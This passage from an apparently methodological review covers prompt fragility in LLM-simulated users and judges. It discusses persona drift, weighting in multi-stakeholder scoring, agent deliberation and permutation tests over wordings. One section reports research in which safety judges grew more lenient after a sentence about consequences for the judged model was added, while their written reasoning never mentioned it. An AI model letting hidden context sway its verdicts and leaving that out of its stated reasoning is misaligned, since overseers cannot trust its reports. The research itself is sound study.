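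Such drift appeared in simulated opinion surveys and in conversations about books and films. Adding details to the persona often reduced it, but the choice of details mattered. In the surveys, adding the user's region, income, education and marital status increased the drift in several models, and then adding answers to questions closely related to the survey topic reduced it.

Lin and colleagues argue that drift naturally results from a model being good at working out what sort of person would be in a given situation. If so, better models could drift more. The evidence for this is mixed. The two smallest and oldest models drifted very little in the conversations about films, but one of them, Gemma 3 4B, drifted the most in the survey.

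They use total variation too, but they estimate it from samples, so chance alone makes it larger than zero. Suppose a simulated user answers yes to a question half the time, whatever the message. With 30 answers per message, the number they used for most models, the shares of yes answers to two messages will differ by about 10 percentage points on average. With five answers per message, the number they used for Gemini 3 Flash, the average difference would be about 25 points. This test therefore needs a repeat baseline too.

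The tester could change the simulated resident's stated priority from quiet to low rent, then ask which building plan and which front door colour the resident prefers. If the description doesn't mention the door, a different colour choice may be a fair guess about a different kind of person. But if it says the resident doesn't mind what colour the door is, a different choice is a warning sign of prompt fragility.

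### Attempts to stop the shifts

Ren and colleagues tried several instructions on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, in 31 cases where a trait had affected unrelated choices, such as the style of a message or an interface. Telling the model not to let the trait affect unrelated choices solved the problem in only 5 cases. An instruction that limited the trait to decisions about risk or money, and told the model to use ordinary, mainstream preferences elsewhere, solved it in 23. But that instruction gives the simulated user mainstream tastes, which would be wrong for a stakeholder who has no preference.

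The researchers also examined the internal workings of the five open models. LLMs use attention, a mechanism that lets the processing of each word draw on information from earlier words. Information about risk could therefore reach the choice of phone case by two routes. The model could draw on the risk sentence when processing the later sentence that declares no colour preference, and carry the information forward from there, or it could draw on the risk sentence directly when processing the question and its options.

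Blocking the route through the neutral sentence increased the average shift in four of the five models. Blocking the direct route reduced it by 72% to 88%. But the models also use the direct route for the sales question, where attitude to risk should matter. Fully blocking that route left only 3% of the target effect on average. Blocking only the 20% of attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) that contributed most to the shifts lowered the average shift from 0.33 to 0.10, but it also removed almost half of the target effect.

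Replacing part of the model's internal representation of the neutral sentence with the corresponding part for a sentence stating a colour preference scored much better. The average shift fell to 0.02, and 98% of the target effect remained. But the simulated user then behaves like someone with a colour preference, so this doesn't produce a neutral user either.

If a tester already knows that risk is irrelevant to a question, a simpler solution is to leave the risk sentence out of that question's prompt. This isn't possible when one choice involves both risk and colour, as with the investment funds.

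Letting the judge answer that the user is indifferent can also help. On a set of colour questions, this extra option reduced Qwen3's average shift from 0.97 to 0.26 without much effect on the sales questions. In Gemma 2 the shift stayed at 0.94. In OLMo 2 the shift almost vanished, but most of the target effect disappeared too, presumably because the model began to call the user indifferent about risk as well. A housing association that adds a "no preference" answer should check that the judge doesn't also use it when the resident has a clear preference.

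### Can the judge's own account settle the matter?

Ren and colleagues tried to check whether the judge had understood that the resident doesn't care about colour by asking it directly. In separate runs, they used the same description and options but asked which colour preference the description states. They compared these answers with the choices on their 160 new questions in each of five models, 800 comparisons in all.

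| | Choice shifted | Choice stable |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of preference reported correctly | 515 | 262 |
| Not reported reliably | 23 | 0 |

An unreliable report was a useful warning, since the choice shifted in all 23 of those cases. But a correct report gave almost no reassurance, because choices still shifted in 66% of the cases with one, compared with 67% of all cases. In the investment experiment, too, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 correctly reported the lack of a colour preference at least 97% of the time, yet the brochure colours strongly affected both models.

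This kind of report shows that the model can find the relevant sentence when asked about it, but not that the sentence determines the choice. The reasoning a judge writes before its verdict might seem more informative, because it is supposed to show how the judge reached that verdict.

Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested this with judges that label answers as safe or unsafe. They added a sentence about what the scores would mean for the model that wrote the answers, which doesn't affect whether an answer is safe. On one set of subtly harmful answers, the share that one judge labelled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. Averaged over two safety benchmarks, the three judges became more lenient by 2 to 3.5 percentage points. The researchers searched one judge's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments for words related to the added sentence and found none.

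The 9.8-point drop is the largest on those two benchmarks, and the judge that produced it ran with some randomness and without a repeat baseline. On another set of answers, the same sentence moved the same judge's verdicts 2.4 points in the other direction. On a third benchmark, of general questions, some shifts were larger, but they went in both directions. The smaller average shift is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect. The search result is also surprisingly clean. The search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", which one would expect to turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so it would be worth checking that the search worked properly.

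A sentence may have affected a verdict even if the model's reasoning never mentions it, and the same caution applies to the explanations models give for moral verdicts. Gupta and colleagues could detect the leniency only because they also had verdicts on the same answers without the added sentence.

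## One judge weighing several stakeholders at once

When a judge scores a plan for several people, it has to estimate how well the plan suits each person and decide how much weight to give each of them. A change in those weights can change the score even if the estimates stay the same. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, by a team mostly at Alibaba, measures how much such scores change when only the plan's presentation changes.

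### Sixty travel plans and their rewrites

The researchers expanded five real requests for group trips into versions for two, three, five and eight travellers with conflicting wishes. They produced a good, a medium and a poor plan for each version, giving 60 seed plans (5 × 4 × 3). A good plan meets every firm requirement and serves the travellers evenly. A medium plan has one or two compromises or doubtful details, while a poor one breaks a requirement, invents details or has an impossible timetable.

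They then rewrote each plan 55 times, using eleven kinds of meaning-preserving edit with five versions of each. Some edits changed the order in which the travellers appeared, or moved the passage about a traveller who loses out. Others paraphrased the text, replaced headings or turned prose into a table. To keep the facts constant, they based the rewrites on a record of every place, time and price in the plan and which requirements it met. They assumed that a person would give every version of a plan the same score, but they didn't test this.

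Qwen3.5-Plus, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored every version from 1 to 10 at temperature zero. They also scored each unchanged seed plan five times as a repeat baseline. Because the verdicts are scores, the researchers used variance (the average squared distance from the mean) instead of a flip rate.

| Plans | 2 travellers | 3 travellers | 5 travellers | 8 travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
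| Medium and good, rewritten | 0.59 | 0.84 | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Medium and good, repeated | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Poor, rewritten | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Poor, repeated | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

For medium and good plans with eight travellers, the scores had a variance of about 1.10 when the plans were rewritten and 0.42 when the same plans were judged repeatedly. The scores of rewritten plans also vary by chance, and the variances of independent sources add up, so presentation itself contributes about 1.10 − 0.42 = 0.68, or 1.6 times as much as chance. The researchers put this at 2.6 times because they divide 1.10 by 0.42 without first subtracting the chance variance. The square root of 0.68 gives a typical shift of 0.8 points on the ten-point scale. With two travellers, the same calculation gives 0.6 points.

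The variance after rewriting grew by a factor of 1.87 between two and eight travellers, but it was highest at five. Nearly three quarters of the increase came from Gemini, whose variance rose from 0.45 to 1.57, while Qwen's rose only from 0.43 to 0.46. Gemini also always gave the same score to the same input, which lowers the pooled repeat baseline. Without Gemini, the ratio for eight travellers is only about 1.5. The results clearly show that presentation affects scores, but the evidence that this effect grows with more stakeholders comes mostly from Gemini.

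For poor plans, the variance instead fell by 71% between two and eight travellers. The researchers suggest that scores near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary. This explains the low figures for larger groups, but not why scores for two travellers varied more for poor plans than for better ones. There were only five poor plans for each group size, so one or two odd plans could be responsible.

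### Which changes of presentation matter

In one example, the travellers were a photographer who likes quiet spots, someone with limited mobility and someone in a hurry to see the famous sights. Changing only the order in which the plan covered them raised Gemini's score from 3.5 to 5.5. DeepSeek's scores for five orders ranged from 3.5 to 8.3, though some of that range is chance, because its scores also varied when the input was exactly the same.

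Across plans of all qualities for eight travellers, three edits that concern the stakeholders produced the most variance: putting the effect before the cause when explaining a trade-off (0.93), moving the evidence about an underserved traveller (0.90) and changing the order of the travellers (0.85). Changes to spacing and bullet points produced a variance of 0.52, compared with 0.34 for exact repeats.

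The researchers conclude that the instability is specific to stakeholders rather than generic, but their figures don't support such a sharp distinction. Ordinary paraphrasing produced 0.84, almost as much as reordering the travellers. The five kinds of edit that concern stakeholders averaged 0.75, and the other six averaged 0.65. The variance from exact repeats also grew by a factor of 1.33 between two and eight travellers, more than it did for all but one of the kinds of edit with a reported growth rate. Larger groups may simply be harder to judge consistently.

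### Misjudged satisfaction and drifting weights

To separate the two sources of error, suppose that person *i*'s true satisfaction with a plan is *u*ᵢ, and that this person should have weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The right score is Σ*w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ. A judge misjudges each satisfaction by *δ*ᵢ, uses a weight that is off by *η*ᵢ, and adds some leftover noise *ε*. Its score is

Σ(*w*ᵢ + *η*ᵢ)(*u*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ) + *ε* = Σ*w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + Σ*w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ + Σ*η*ᵢ*u*ᵢ + Σ*η*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ + *ε*

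On the right, the right score comes first, followed by the error from misjudged satisfaction, the error from drifting weights, a usually small product of the two, and the noise. If all the errors average zero and are independent of each other (except that the weight errors may be related), the variances add:

Var(score) = Σ*w*ᵢ²Var(*δ*ᵢ) + Var(Σ*η*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + ΣVar(*η*ᵢ)Var(*δ*ᵢ) + Var(*ε*)

Suppose a plan satisfies one resident at level 9 and another at level 3. With equal weights, the score is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 3 = 6. If the first resident's weight drifts to 0.6 and the other's falls to 0.4, the score rises to 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6, even though nobody's preferences have changed and the judge has assessed both residents correctly. The judge would also have given 6.6 if it had kept the weights equal but overrated the second resident's satisfaction by 1.2 points, so we can't tell from the total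 score which error occurred.

If both residents had been at level 6, the drift would have had no effect. Because the weights must add up to 1, whatever one person gains the others lose, so drift matters only when satisfaction differs between people. If all weights drift equally and none is more closely tied to another, the drift term is

Var(Σ*η*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) = *n*²/(*n* − 1) × Var(*η*) × Var(*u*)

where *n* is the number of people and Var(*u*) measures how much satisfaction differs between them. The first factor rises from 4 for two people to about 9 for eight, which might suggest that larger groups must suffer more. But the average weight in a larger group is also smaller. If each weight drifts by a constant percentage of its size, the whole term shrinks in proportion to 1/(*n* − 1).

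### How much the weights really drift

The researchers asked Gemini to report a weight and a satisfaction score for each traveller, and a program then calculated the total. For one version of a plan for five travellers, Gemini gave satisfaction scores of 8, 8, 1, 2 and 6. It gave the two unhappy travellers more weight, and the other three less, than it did on average across all the rewrites of that plan. This change in weights alone lowered the total from about 4.4 to 3.7. The researchers had written this plan, among others, to be good for everyone, so the scores of 1 and 2 may be a bigger mistake than the weights.

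Drifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance in scores. For eight travellers, they moved the total by about a tenth of a point on average, although the highest and lowest shifts within a set of rewrites typically differed by 0.61 points. Most of the instability therefore came from changes in Gemini's estimates of how satisfied each traveller would be. However, these are the weights Gemini gave when prompted, and a judge that gives only an overall score may not combine people's interests this way.

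*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) isolates the weighting problem by giving models the satisfaction scores. In one case, two users rate option C at 1 and 9 and option D at 4 and 4. C has the higher total, but D is better for the less satisfied user. When told whether to maximize the total or the lower of the two scores, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus chose correctly in all 1,500 trials.

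Without a stated rule, the models' choices were much less stable. Repeating the same prompt changed the choice in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen. Presenting the options as restaurants instead of abstract choices changed it in 15% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 18% for Qwen. The new setting added about 7 points for GPT and 8 for Qwen, but nothing for Claude. Misjudged satisfaction can't explain any of these changes, because the prompt contained every rating.

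When Du told the models that the users wanted to decide how to balance their preferences, the models almost always explained the alternatives and asked which one to use. A housing association could tell its judge the same thing to find out where the judge needs a rule.

### Fixing the weights before scoring

*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* proposes a method called DECOMPR as a remedy. It sets the weights from the request and the travellers' profiles before the judge sees any plan. The judge then assesses the plan for one traveller at a time. Programs check facts and firm requirements where possible, and a fixed formula combines the results.

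People whose needs are harder to meet get more weight, so that a plan can't score well by pleasing only the easy travellers. A parser gives each person a difficulty score *d*ᵢ based on their firm requirements, softer preferences and conflicts with others. The weights are

*w*ᵢ = exp(*d*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σexp(*d*ⱼ/*τ*)

where a larger *τ* makes the weights more equal. In the researchers' illustration, three travellers have difficulty scores of 5, 1 and 3, and *τ* is 2. Their weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. A plan that satisfies them at 40%, 95% and 80% scores 0.72 with equal weights but only 0.55 with these, because it fails the traveller who is hardest to please.

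To test stability, the researchers kept Gemini's satisfaction scores for the medium and good plans and changed only the weights:

| Scoring method | Variance, 2 travellers | Variance, 8 travellers | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.45 | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Separate scores, Gemini's weights | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.58 |
| Separate scores, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Separate scores, DECOMPR weights (*τ* = 5) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1.18 |

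Most of the improvement for eight travellers came from scoring people separately, which reduced the variance from 1.57 to 0.96. Fixing the weights reduced it further to 0.75, but made no difference for five travellers and slightly increased the variance for two. Equal weights did as well as the ones DECOMPR chooses, so this test supports fixing the weights in advance, but not DECOMPR's particular choice. A checklist of yes-or-no questions, although structured, did worse than a single overall score for eight travellers, with a variance of 2.22.

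The researchers also used the scores to train a planning model, which writes several plans for each request and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Noise in the scores can put a plan on the wrong side of that average. The researchers calculate that if noise varies as much as true quality in a group of eight plans, a plan whose true quality is one standard deviation above average will score above average 86% of the time.

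In tests on 650 group trips from *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark that covers 22 kinds of group, training with DECOMPR produced 8.8% higher group satisfaction and 7.3% higher fairness than training with a single overall score. The researchers' claim that the advantage grows with difficulty is true only of fairness. The advantage in satisfaction fell from 11% on easy trips to 6% on hard ones.

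DECOMPR also differs from the overall score in several ways, including the separate assessments and the programs that check facts, so the training experiment can't show how much of the gain came from fixed weights. The task is also still very hard for current agents. In the benchmark's own tests, every model produced valid plans less than 12% of the time.

### When an edited description should change the weights

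Fixed weights are useful when somebody rewrites a plan, because the people stay the same. But editing a person's description may change how much that person should count. Suppose the second of the two residents, whose satisfaction with the plan is 3, develops an illness that makes step-free access essential. Their satisfaction falls to 2, and the association decides to raise their weight from 0.5 to 0.7. The score should drop from 6 to 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1. If the association keeps the old weights, the score drops only to 5.5, and the judge looks much less sensitive to the change than it should be.

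Recalculating the weights after each edit solves this problem but may bring back prompt fragility. DECOMPR's difficulty score depends on how the parser divides a profile into requirements. If rewording the third traveller's profile makes the parser count one requirement as two, that person's difficulty rises from 3 to 4 and their weight from 0.24 to 0.35. The plan's score then rises from 0.55 to 0.58, although nobody wants anything different. The published tests couldn't detect this because they reworded the plans but not the profiles.

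Some changes in values may also have no effect on the weights. A resident might say they would gladly give way to neighbours with small children. This should probably reduce the resident's weight, but the formula counts only requirements, preferences and conflicts.

The association could therefore test the weights separately from the satisfaction scores. It would first reword each resident's description and check that the weights stay the same, then make a few edits that change what a resident values and check that the weights move as intended. When comparing verdicts before and after an edit, it should calculate the new score twice, once with the old weights and once with the new. The difference between those two scores is the part of the change that comes from the weights.

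Asking the judge many times and averaging its answers removes random drift, but the result still reflects the judge's average weights, which may not be the ones the association would choose. The association therefore still needs to choose a rule for weighing the stakeholders.

### Giving each stakeholder an agent

Another approach is to simulate each stakeholder with a separate agent and let the agents discuss their differences. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested whether agents keep their own priorities during such discussions. Three copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, represented a clinic's patients, doctor and scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and the doctor's overtime from 1 to 9.

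The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds. In one version they saw only each other's numbers, and in another they also exchanged reasons and objections. For comparison, a program that didn't use the model moved each agent's ratings 35% of the way toward the group average in every round.

The researchers tested whether each agent still gave more weight to its own main concern than the other two agents did. The main concern was waiting time for the patients' agent, overtime for the doctor's, and idle time for the scheduler's. Three agents in four clinic situations made twelve comparisons.

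| Stage | Own priority kept | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging numbers | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging numbers and reasons | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After plain averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The prompts repeated the agents' roles in every round and included the instruction "Do not move merely to create consensus," but this evidently wasn't enough for such a small model. Averaging was bound to get a perfect result, because moving every agent part of the way toward the same point can't change their order. After three rounds, each agent's distance from the average was 0.65³, or 27%, of what it had been, so the priorities remained but were much weaker.

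Discussion also made the agents less responsive to the clinic's situation. When the prompt described a clinic running late with a lot of overtime, the average rating for overtime rose by 2.5 points before discussion. After discussion, it rose by only 1.0 point with numbers alone and 1.3 with reasons. Plain averaging kept the full 2.5 points, again by construction.

Boresta and colleagues measured agreement separately, and it was a poor guide to whether the agents kept their priorities. When patients had long waits, the spread between the agents' weights was about 0.047 both before and after they exchanged reasons. But before the exchange, each agent gave its own main concern 7 to 9 percentage points more weight than the others did, and afterwards these gaps were between −2 and 2 points. The agents still disagreed, but no longer in line with their roles. Some of the remaining disagreement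 may be chance, because each initial rating was an average of about twenty answers, while each rating after discussion was a single answer.

The loss of priorities changed the schedule an optimisation program chose for a typical clinic situation. With the average weights from before discussion, the program chose a schedule with 86 minutes of total waiting and no idle time or overtime. With the weights from after either kind of discussion, it chose one with 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. Plain averaging did not change the choice.

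Larger models can also lose distinct positions in discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, gave agents different facts and opposing views on ethical and political questions. Over three rounds, the agents' positions became more alike, and 22% to 72% of the relevant facts disappeared from what the group wrote. Agents naturally lose some facts when they restate their case, but they lost much more in discussion. On questions from the news, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the relevant facts when they worked alone and 68% when they all talked to each other. Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions apart but hardly helped preserve the facts.

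The housing association could avoid much of this by asking each simulated resident separately, saving the first answers and combining them with a written rule. If it also wants a discussion, it can use the saved answers to check whether the outcome still reflects each resident's priorities.

Even the first answers may not reflect priorities, though. In a second experiment, Boresta and colleagues had agents choose between emergency department plans that traded shorter waits against longer opening hours. Qwen3.5-9B chose the same plan in both presentation orders only 19% to 26% of the time, depending on its role, because it usually picked whichever plan came first. The plans' features clearly helped to predict the choice for only two of six combinations of model and role. Averaging such agents' choices would preserve this bias, since agents built on the same model can react the same way to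 how a question is presented.

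## Panels of personas and the statistics of reworded messages

Generative surveying replaces the people in a market survey with a panel of personas, all played by the same language model. Helm and Priebe (2026) found that a wording often pushes the whole panel the same way. A large panel doesn't solve this form of prompt fragility, because averaging should cancel the odd reactions of individual personas but not a shift they all share.

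The researchers created 100 simulated shoppers, each with an age, gender, occupation, income level and marital status. Each of ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families played every shopper and answered yes or no to sentences about buying sneakers or boots, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of boots." They used 50 wordings for sneakers and 25 for boots, and presented each wording to each shopper 20 times, so every model gave 150,000 answers.

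To look for false alarms, they drew two separate sets of wordings for the sneakers alone and compared the sets as if they described different products. A test with the usual 5% threshold should find a difference in about 5% of runs. The sign test, a standard choice, counts how many shoppers said yes more often to the first set than to the second and checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin tosses would produce. With 50 shoppers, it found a difference in 31% to 72% of runs, excluding one model that always answered yes. In some settings, standard tests gave false alarms over 80% of the time.

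Larger panels made the problem worse. With five wordings in each set and five repeats, the false alarm rate for the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model rose from 20% with 10 shoppers to 59% with 50.

### One wording moves the whole panel

Helm and Priebe explain this with a model of the log-odds of a yes. In slightly simplified notation, it is

log-odds(yes) = *θ*ᵢ + *βx* + *u*ⱼ + *v*ᵢⱼ

- *θ*ᵢ is shopper *i*'s general tendency to say yes.
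- *x* is 0 for sneakers and 1 for boots, so *β* is the effect of the product.
- *u*ⱼ is the shift that wording *j* causes in every shopper.
- *v*ᵢⱼ is shopper *i*'s own reaction to wording *j*.

For the Mistral model with 8 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that 46% of the variance from wording was common to all shoppers and that *u* had a standard deviation of about 1.13. A wording one standard deviation above average would therefore raise a typical shopper's chance of saying yes from 50% to 76%.

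As printed, though, the model can't produce the false alarms. It gives wording number *j* the same shift for both products, so *u*ⱼ cancels when you subtract one product's answers from the other's. The argument works if each product's wordings have their own shifts. That is also more realistic, since the sneaker and boot sentences don't come in matching pairs. With *N* shoppers, *M* wordings per product and *R* repeats, the variance of the average difference in log-odds is then roughly

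2*σ*ᵤ²/*M* + 2*σ*ᵥ²/(*NM*) + 2*σ*ₑ²/(*NMR*)

where *σ*ₑ² is the chance variation in a single answer. The number of shoppers doesn't appear in the first term, so a bigger panel can't reduce it.

For the same Mistral model with five wordings per set, the first term is 0.51, while the second is 0.012 with 50 shoppers. A standard test misses the first term because it estimates its uncertainty from the differences between shoppers. If we ignore chance variation between repeats, a test that compares the average difference with the spread between shoppers would give a false alarm 77% of the time with 50 shoppers and 92% of the time with 500. The sign test's actual rate with 50 shoppers was 65%. Fifty personas who share a reaction to a wording are not 50 independent observations, and Bellibatlu and colleagues' seven Qwen judges were not independent either.

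Researchers who study people make the same mistake. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, looked at brain-scanning experiments in which every participant sees the same few faces or words. If one of the angry faces is especially striking, it affects every participant, and researchers using a standard analysis can mistake its effect for an effect of anger. In most of the datasets they reanalysed, ignoring the differences between stimuli inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200%.

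### Testing an edit by flipping signs

Helm and Priebe's solution is a permutation test that treats each pair of wordings, rather than each shopper, as one observation. To test an edit to a preference description, it would go like this:

1. Write *M* wordings of the original description and *M* of the edited one, and pair them up.
2. For each pair, calculate the share of the panel that chooses a given plan under the original description, minus the share under the edited one.
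3. Average the *M* differences.
4. Recalculate the average for every possible way of putting a plus or minus sign in front of each difference. There are 2ᴹ ways.
5. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

If the edit has no effect beyond the wording, chance determines which description in each pair gets the higher share, so every pattern of signs is equally likely.

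Suppose the housing association has 100 simulated residents of different ages and occupations, and weakens their shared description from "needs quiet" to "would like quiet". It writes both versions in six ways and counts how many residents choose the quieter, more expensive plan. These results are invented:

| Wording pair | "Needs" | "Would like" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 72% | 12 points |
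| 2 | 79% | 70% | 9 points |
| 3 | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| 4 | 75% | 71% | 4 points |
| 5 | 82% | 80% | 2 points |
| 6 | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

The average difference is 10 points. Only two of the 64 sign patterns give an average at least that far from zero: the observed one, with every sign positive, and the one with every sign negative. The p-value is therefore 2/64, or 0.031.

If the fifth difference had been −2 instead of 2, the average would have been 9.3 points, and four patterns would have been at least as extreme, raising the p-value to 4/64, or 0.0625. So with six pairs, a two-sided test at the 5% level can give a significant result only if all six differences point the same way, however small any of them is.

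The permutation test worked well when the researchers checked it with two sets of sneaker wordings. With 50 shoppers, its false alarm rate was between 2% and 8% for the nine models that didn't always say yes, about what 200 runs of a test with a true rate near 5% would produce.

### How many wordings a test needs

With M pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ᴹ, because the mirror image of the real pattern is always as extreme. Five pairs give 2/32, or 0.0625, so the test needs at least six pairs to reach the 5% level, however large the panel or the effect. An association that predicted the direction before seeing the results could use a one-sided test instead, which counts only one of the two patterns and can reach 0.031 with five pairs.

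This contradicts the researchers' claim that, for any fixed number of wordings, the test's power (its probability of detecting a real effect) approaches 100% as the panel grows. With five pairs, an exact two-sided test at the 5% level has no power. With six or more, the claim holds for the model as printed, because the wording shifts cancel and a large enough panel gives every difference the correct sign. But it fails when each message has its own wording shifts, which are the reason the permutation test is needed.

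Suppose an edit changes the log-odds by 1, enough to move a resident from 50% to 73%, and wording matters as much as it did for the 8-billion-parameter Mistral model. Even with infinitely many residents, each pair of wordings would show the effect in the right direction only about 73% of the time. All six pairs would do so 0.73⁶ of the time, so power would level off at about 16%. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* reports the same kind of limit for human participants who all respond to one sample of stimuli.

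For a large panel, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is roughly

*M* ≈ 7.8 × 2*σ*ᵤ²/*β*²

which comes to about 20 in this example. Fewer may be enough if the association writes each pair from the same template, such as "The resident needs quiet" and "The resident would like quiet". The shift caused by the template then cancels, leaving only the shift caused by the words that differ.

Helm and Priebe nevertheless report that with five wordings and 50 shoppers, their test detected a difference between sneakers and boots in 49% of runs for the larger Mistral model. This may be partly because of how they calculate p-values. They draw sign patterns at random instead of going through all of them, then divide the number of extreme ones by the number of draws. When five pairs all agree, the correct p-value is 0.0625, but with 100 random draws the estimate would be 0.05 or lower about 40% of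 the time.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this calculation tends to produce too many false alarms. With 20 draws, a test at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. They correct this by adding 1 to both the number of extreme patterns and the number of draws. A tester with a dozen wordings can easily avoid the problem by having a computer go through all 4,096 sign patterns.

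### Wordings before repeats

The variance formula also shows how to spend a limited number of calls to the model. More repeats reduce only the last term, more personas reduce the last two, and more wordings reduce all three. Helm and Priebe's results fit this well. The table shows how often their test detected a difference between sneakers and boots with 50 shoppers:

| Model | 5 wordings, 5 repeats | 5 wordings, 20 repeats | 20 wordings, 5 repeats |
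|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 16% | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 66% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 28% | 29% | 90% |

The last two columns use equal numbers of calls. Quadrupling the repeats gained almost nothing, while quadrupling the wordings usually helped a lot. The problem with the p-values probably makes the five-wording figures too high, which strengthens the case for more wordings. None of the budgets helped with two small Qwen models, whose answers were yes about 97% of the time and so had little room to change.

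A tester may also need more than one judge. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) works through an artificial example in which LLMs score texts by language learners. One call per text gives a reliability of 0.74, where 1 would mean that wording, model and chance had no effect on how the texts compare. Reliability is 0.78 with five repeats, 0.84 with four calls that each use a different wording, and 0.88 with four calls that combine two wordings with two models. Kishore chose the underlying variances, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic, not how real judges behave.

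Real judges can differ even more. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges rated the safety of 141 chatbot answers under several wordings. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating and the wording for less than 0.5%, so adding judges would have helped much more than adding wordings. Another 12.4% came from wordings affecting the judges differently. These effects partly cancel across a panel of different models, but not with a single model. In Messing's projections, using three wordings and three judges with no repeats cut the standard error by 49% compared with one wording and one judge. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5% and cost about 13 times as much.

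Another option is to give each persona its own wordings. Westfall and colleagues note that the standard analysis is correct if no two participants see the same stimuli, because then no shared stimulus can shift all their responses together. With simulated people, this requires no extra calls. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) already varies the prompt across personas to widen the range of answers, for example by moving the persona from the system message, which holds standing instructions, to the user's message.

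The drawback is that somebody has to check all those wordings. If each of a hundred residents had their own wording, the association would need a hundred pairs of descriptions, each pair differing only in how much the resident values quiet. Kishore recommends six to ten paraphrases that two experts have confirmed as equivalent. The association could divide these among the residents, but it would then have to average the results for each wording and treat those averages as its observations.

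### A significant effect can still be the wrong one

Helm and Priebe used a model to write and check their paraphrases, but some of the paraphrases differ in meaning, which is why human checking matters. In one sneaker sentence the speaker asks for "running shoes", and in another the speaker wants to add sneakers to a "collection". A shopper could reasonably accept one and reject the other, so part of the measured wording effect may be a real difference in meaning. The boot list also includes stronger statements, such as "I need to buy boots" and "I'm set on purchasing boots", which have no counterparts among the sneaker sentences. A permutation test could therefore find a significant difference between the lists even if the shoppers liked both products equally.

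The effect also depended on which model played the shoppers. In both families, it was largest in the models with 14 billion parameters and fell sharply in the bigger ones. There is only weak evidence for the reversal the researchers highlight, in which Mistral 8B preferred sneakers and Qwen3 8B preferred boots. Even with 20 wordings, the test detected a difference in Qwen3 8B in only 7% of runs, barely more than the 5% expected if it had no preference. The differences in effect size are clearer and are reason enough to repeat a panel study with several models.

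With enough repeats, even a trivial edit becomes statistically significant. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama 3 8B whether "RA Fisher", a statistician, was great, and got a yes 87.0% of the time. When they wrote "R.A. Fisher" instead, the figure was 94.8%. They collected 168,700 answers to each version, but about 210 would usually have been enough to detect a difference that large. (The paper words the second question in two ways, "great" and "a great man", so the dots may not have been the only change.)

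One proposed test compares an edited question with a set of equivalent ones. The test statistic is the smallest of the distances |*p*ⱼ − *p*′|, where *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the shares of yes answers to *m* equivalent wordings and *p*′ is the share for the edited version. The edit counts as a real change only if its result is far from those of all the equivalent wordings. For a simulated resident, this would show whether an edit changes the answers more than rewording can, which is often more useful to know than whether it changes them at all.

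An effect can also persist across many wordings when it shouldn't exist at all. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, had two models rewrite 3,000 complaints about financial companies in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, levels of education and social positions, while keeping the facts the same. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each customer should get. Styles associated with older, college-educated and better-off people got slightly more generous remedies. These gaps appeared again in the 1,000 complaints held back for a final test, where no gap in the share of customers who received money was larger than half a percentage point. Two outside models flagged important changes of fact in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites they checked, which could explain part of such small gaps. If the facts did stay the same, though, the remedies should have too, and a statistically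 significant gap only shows that the systems made a consistent error.

When an edit should have an effect, the tester also needs to know how large that effect should be. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, compared GPT-4's effects with those from experiments on people. GPT-4's effect was larger in 68.4% of comparisons in one collection of experiments and 52.9% in another. More repeats would have measured GPT-4's effects more precisely without bringing them closer to the human effects. Similarly, only real tenants' choices could show whether the 10-point drop in the invented example is the right size.

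## Everyday moral dilemmas retold in other ways

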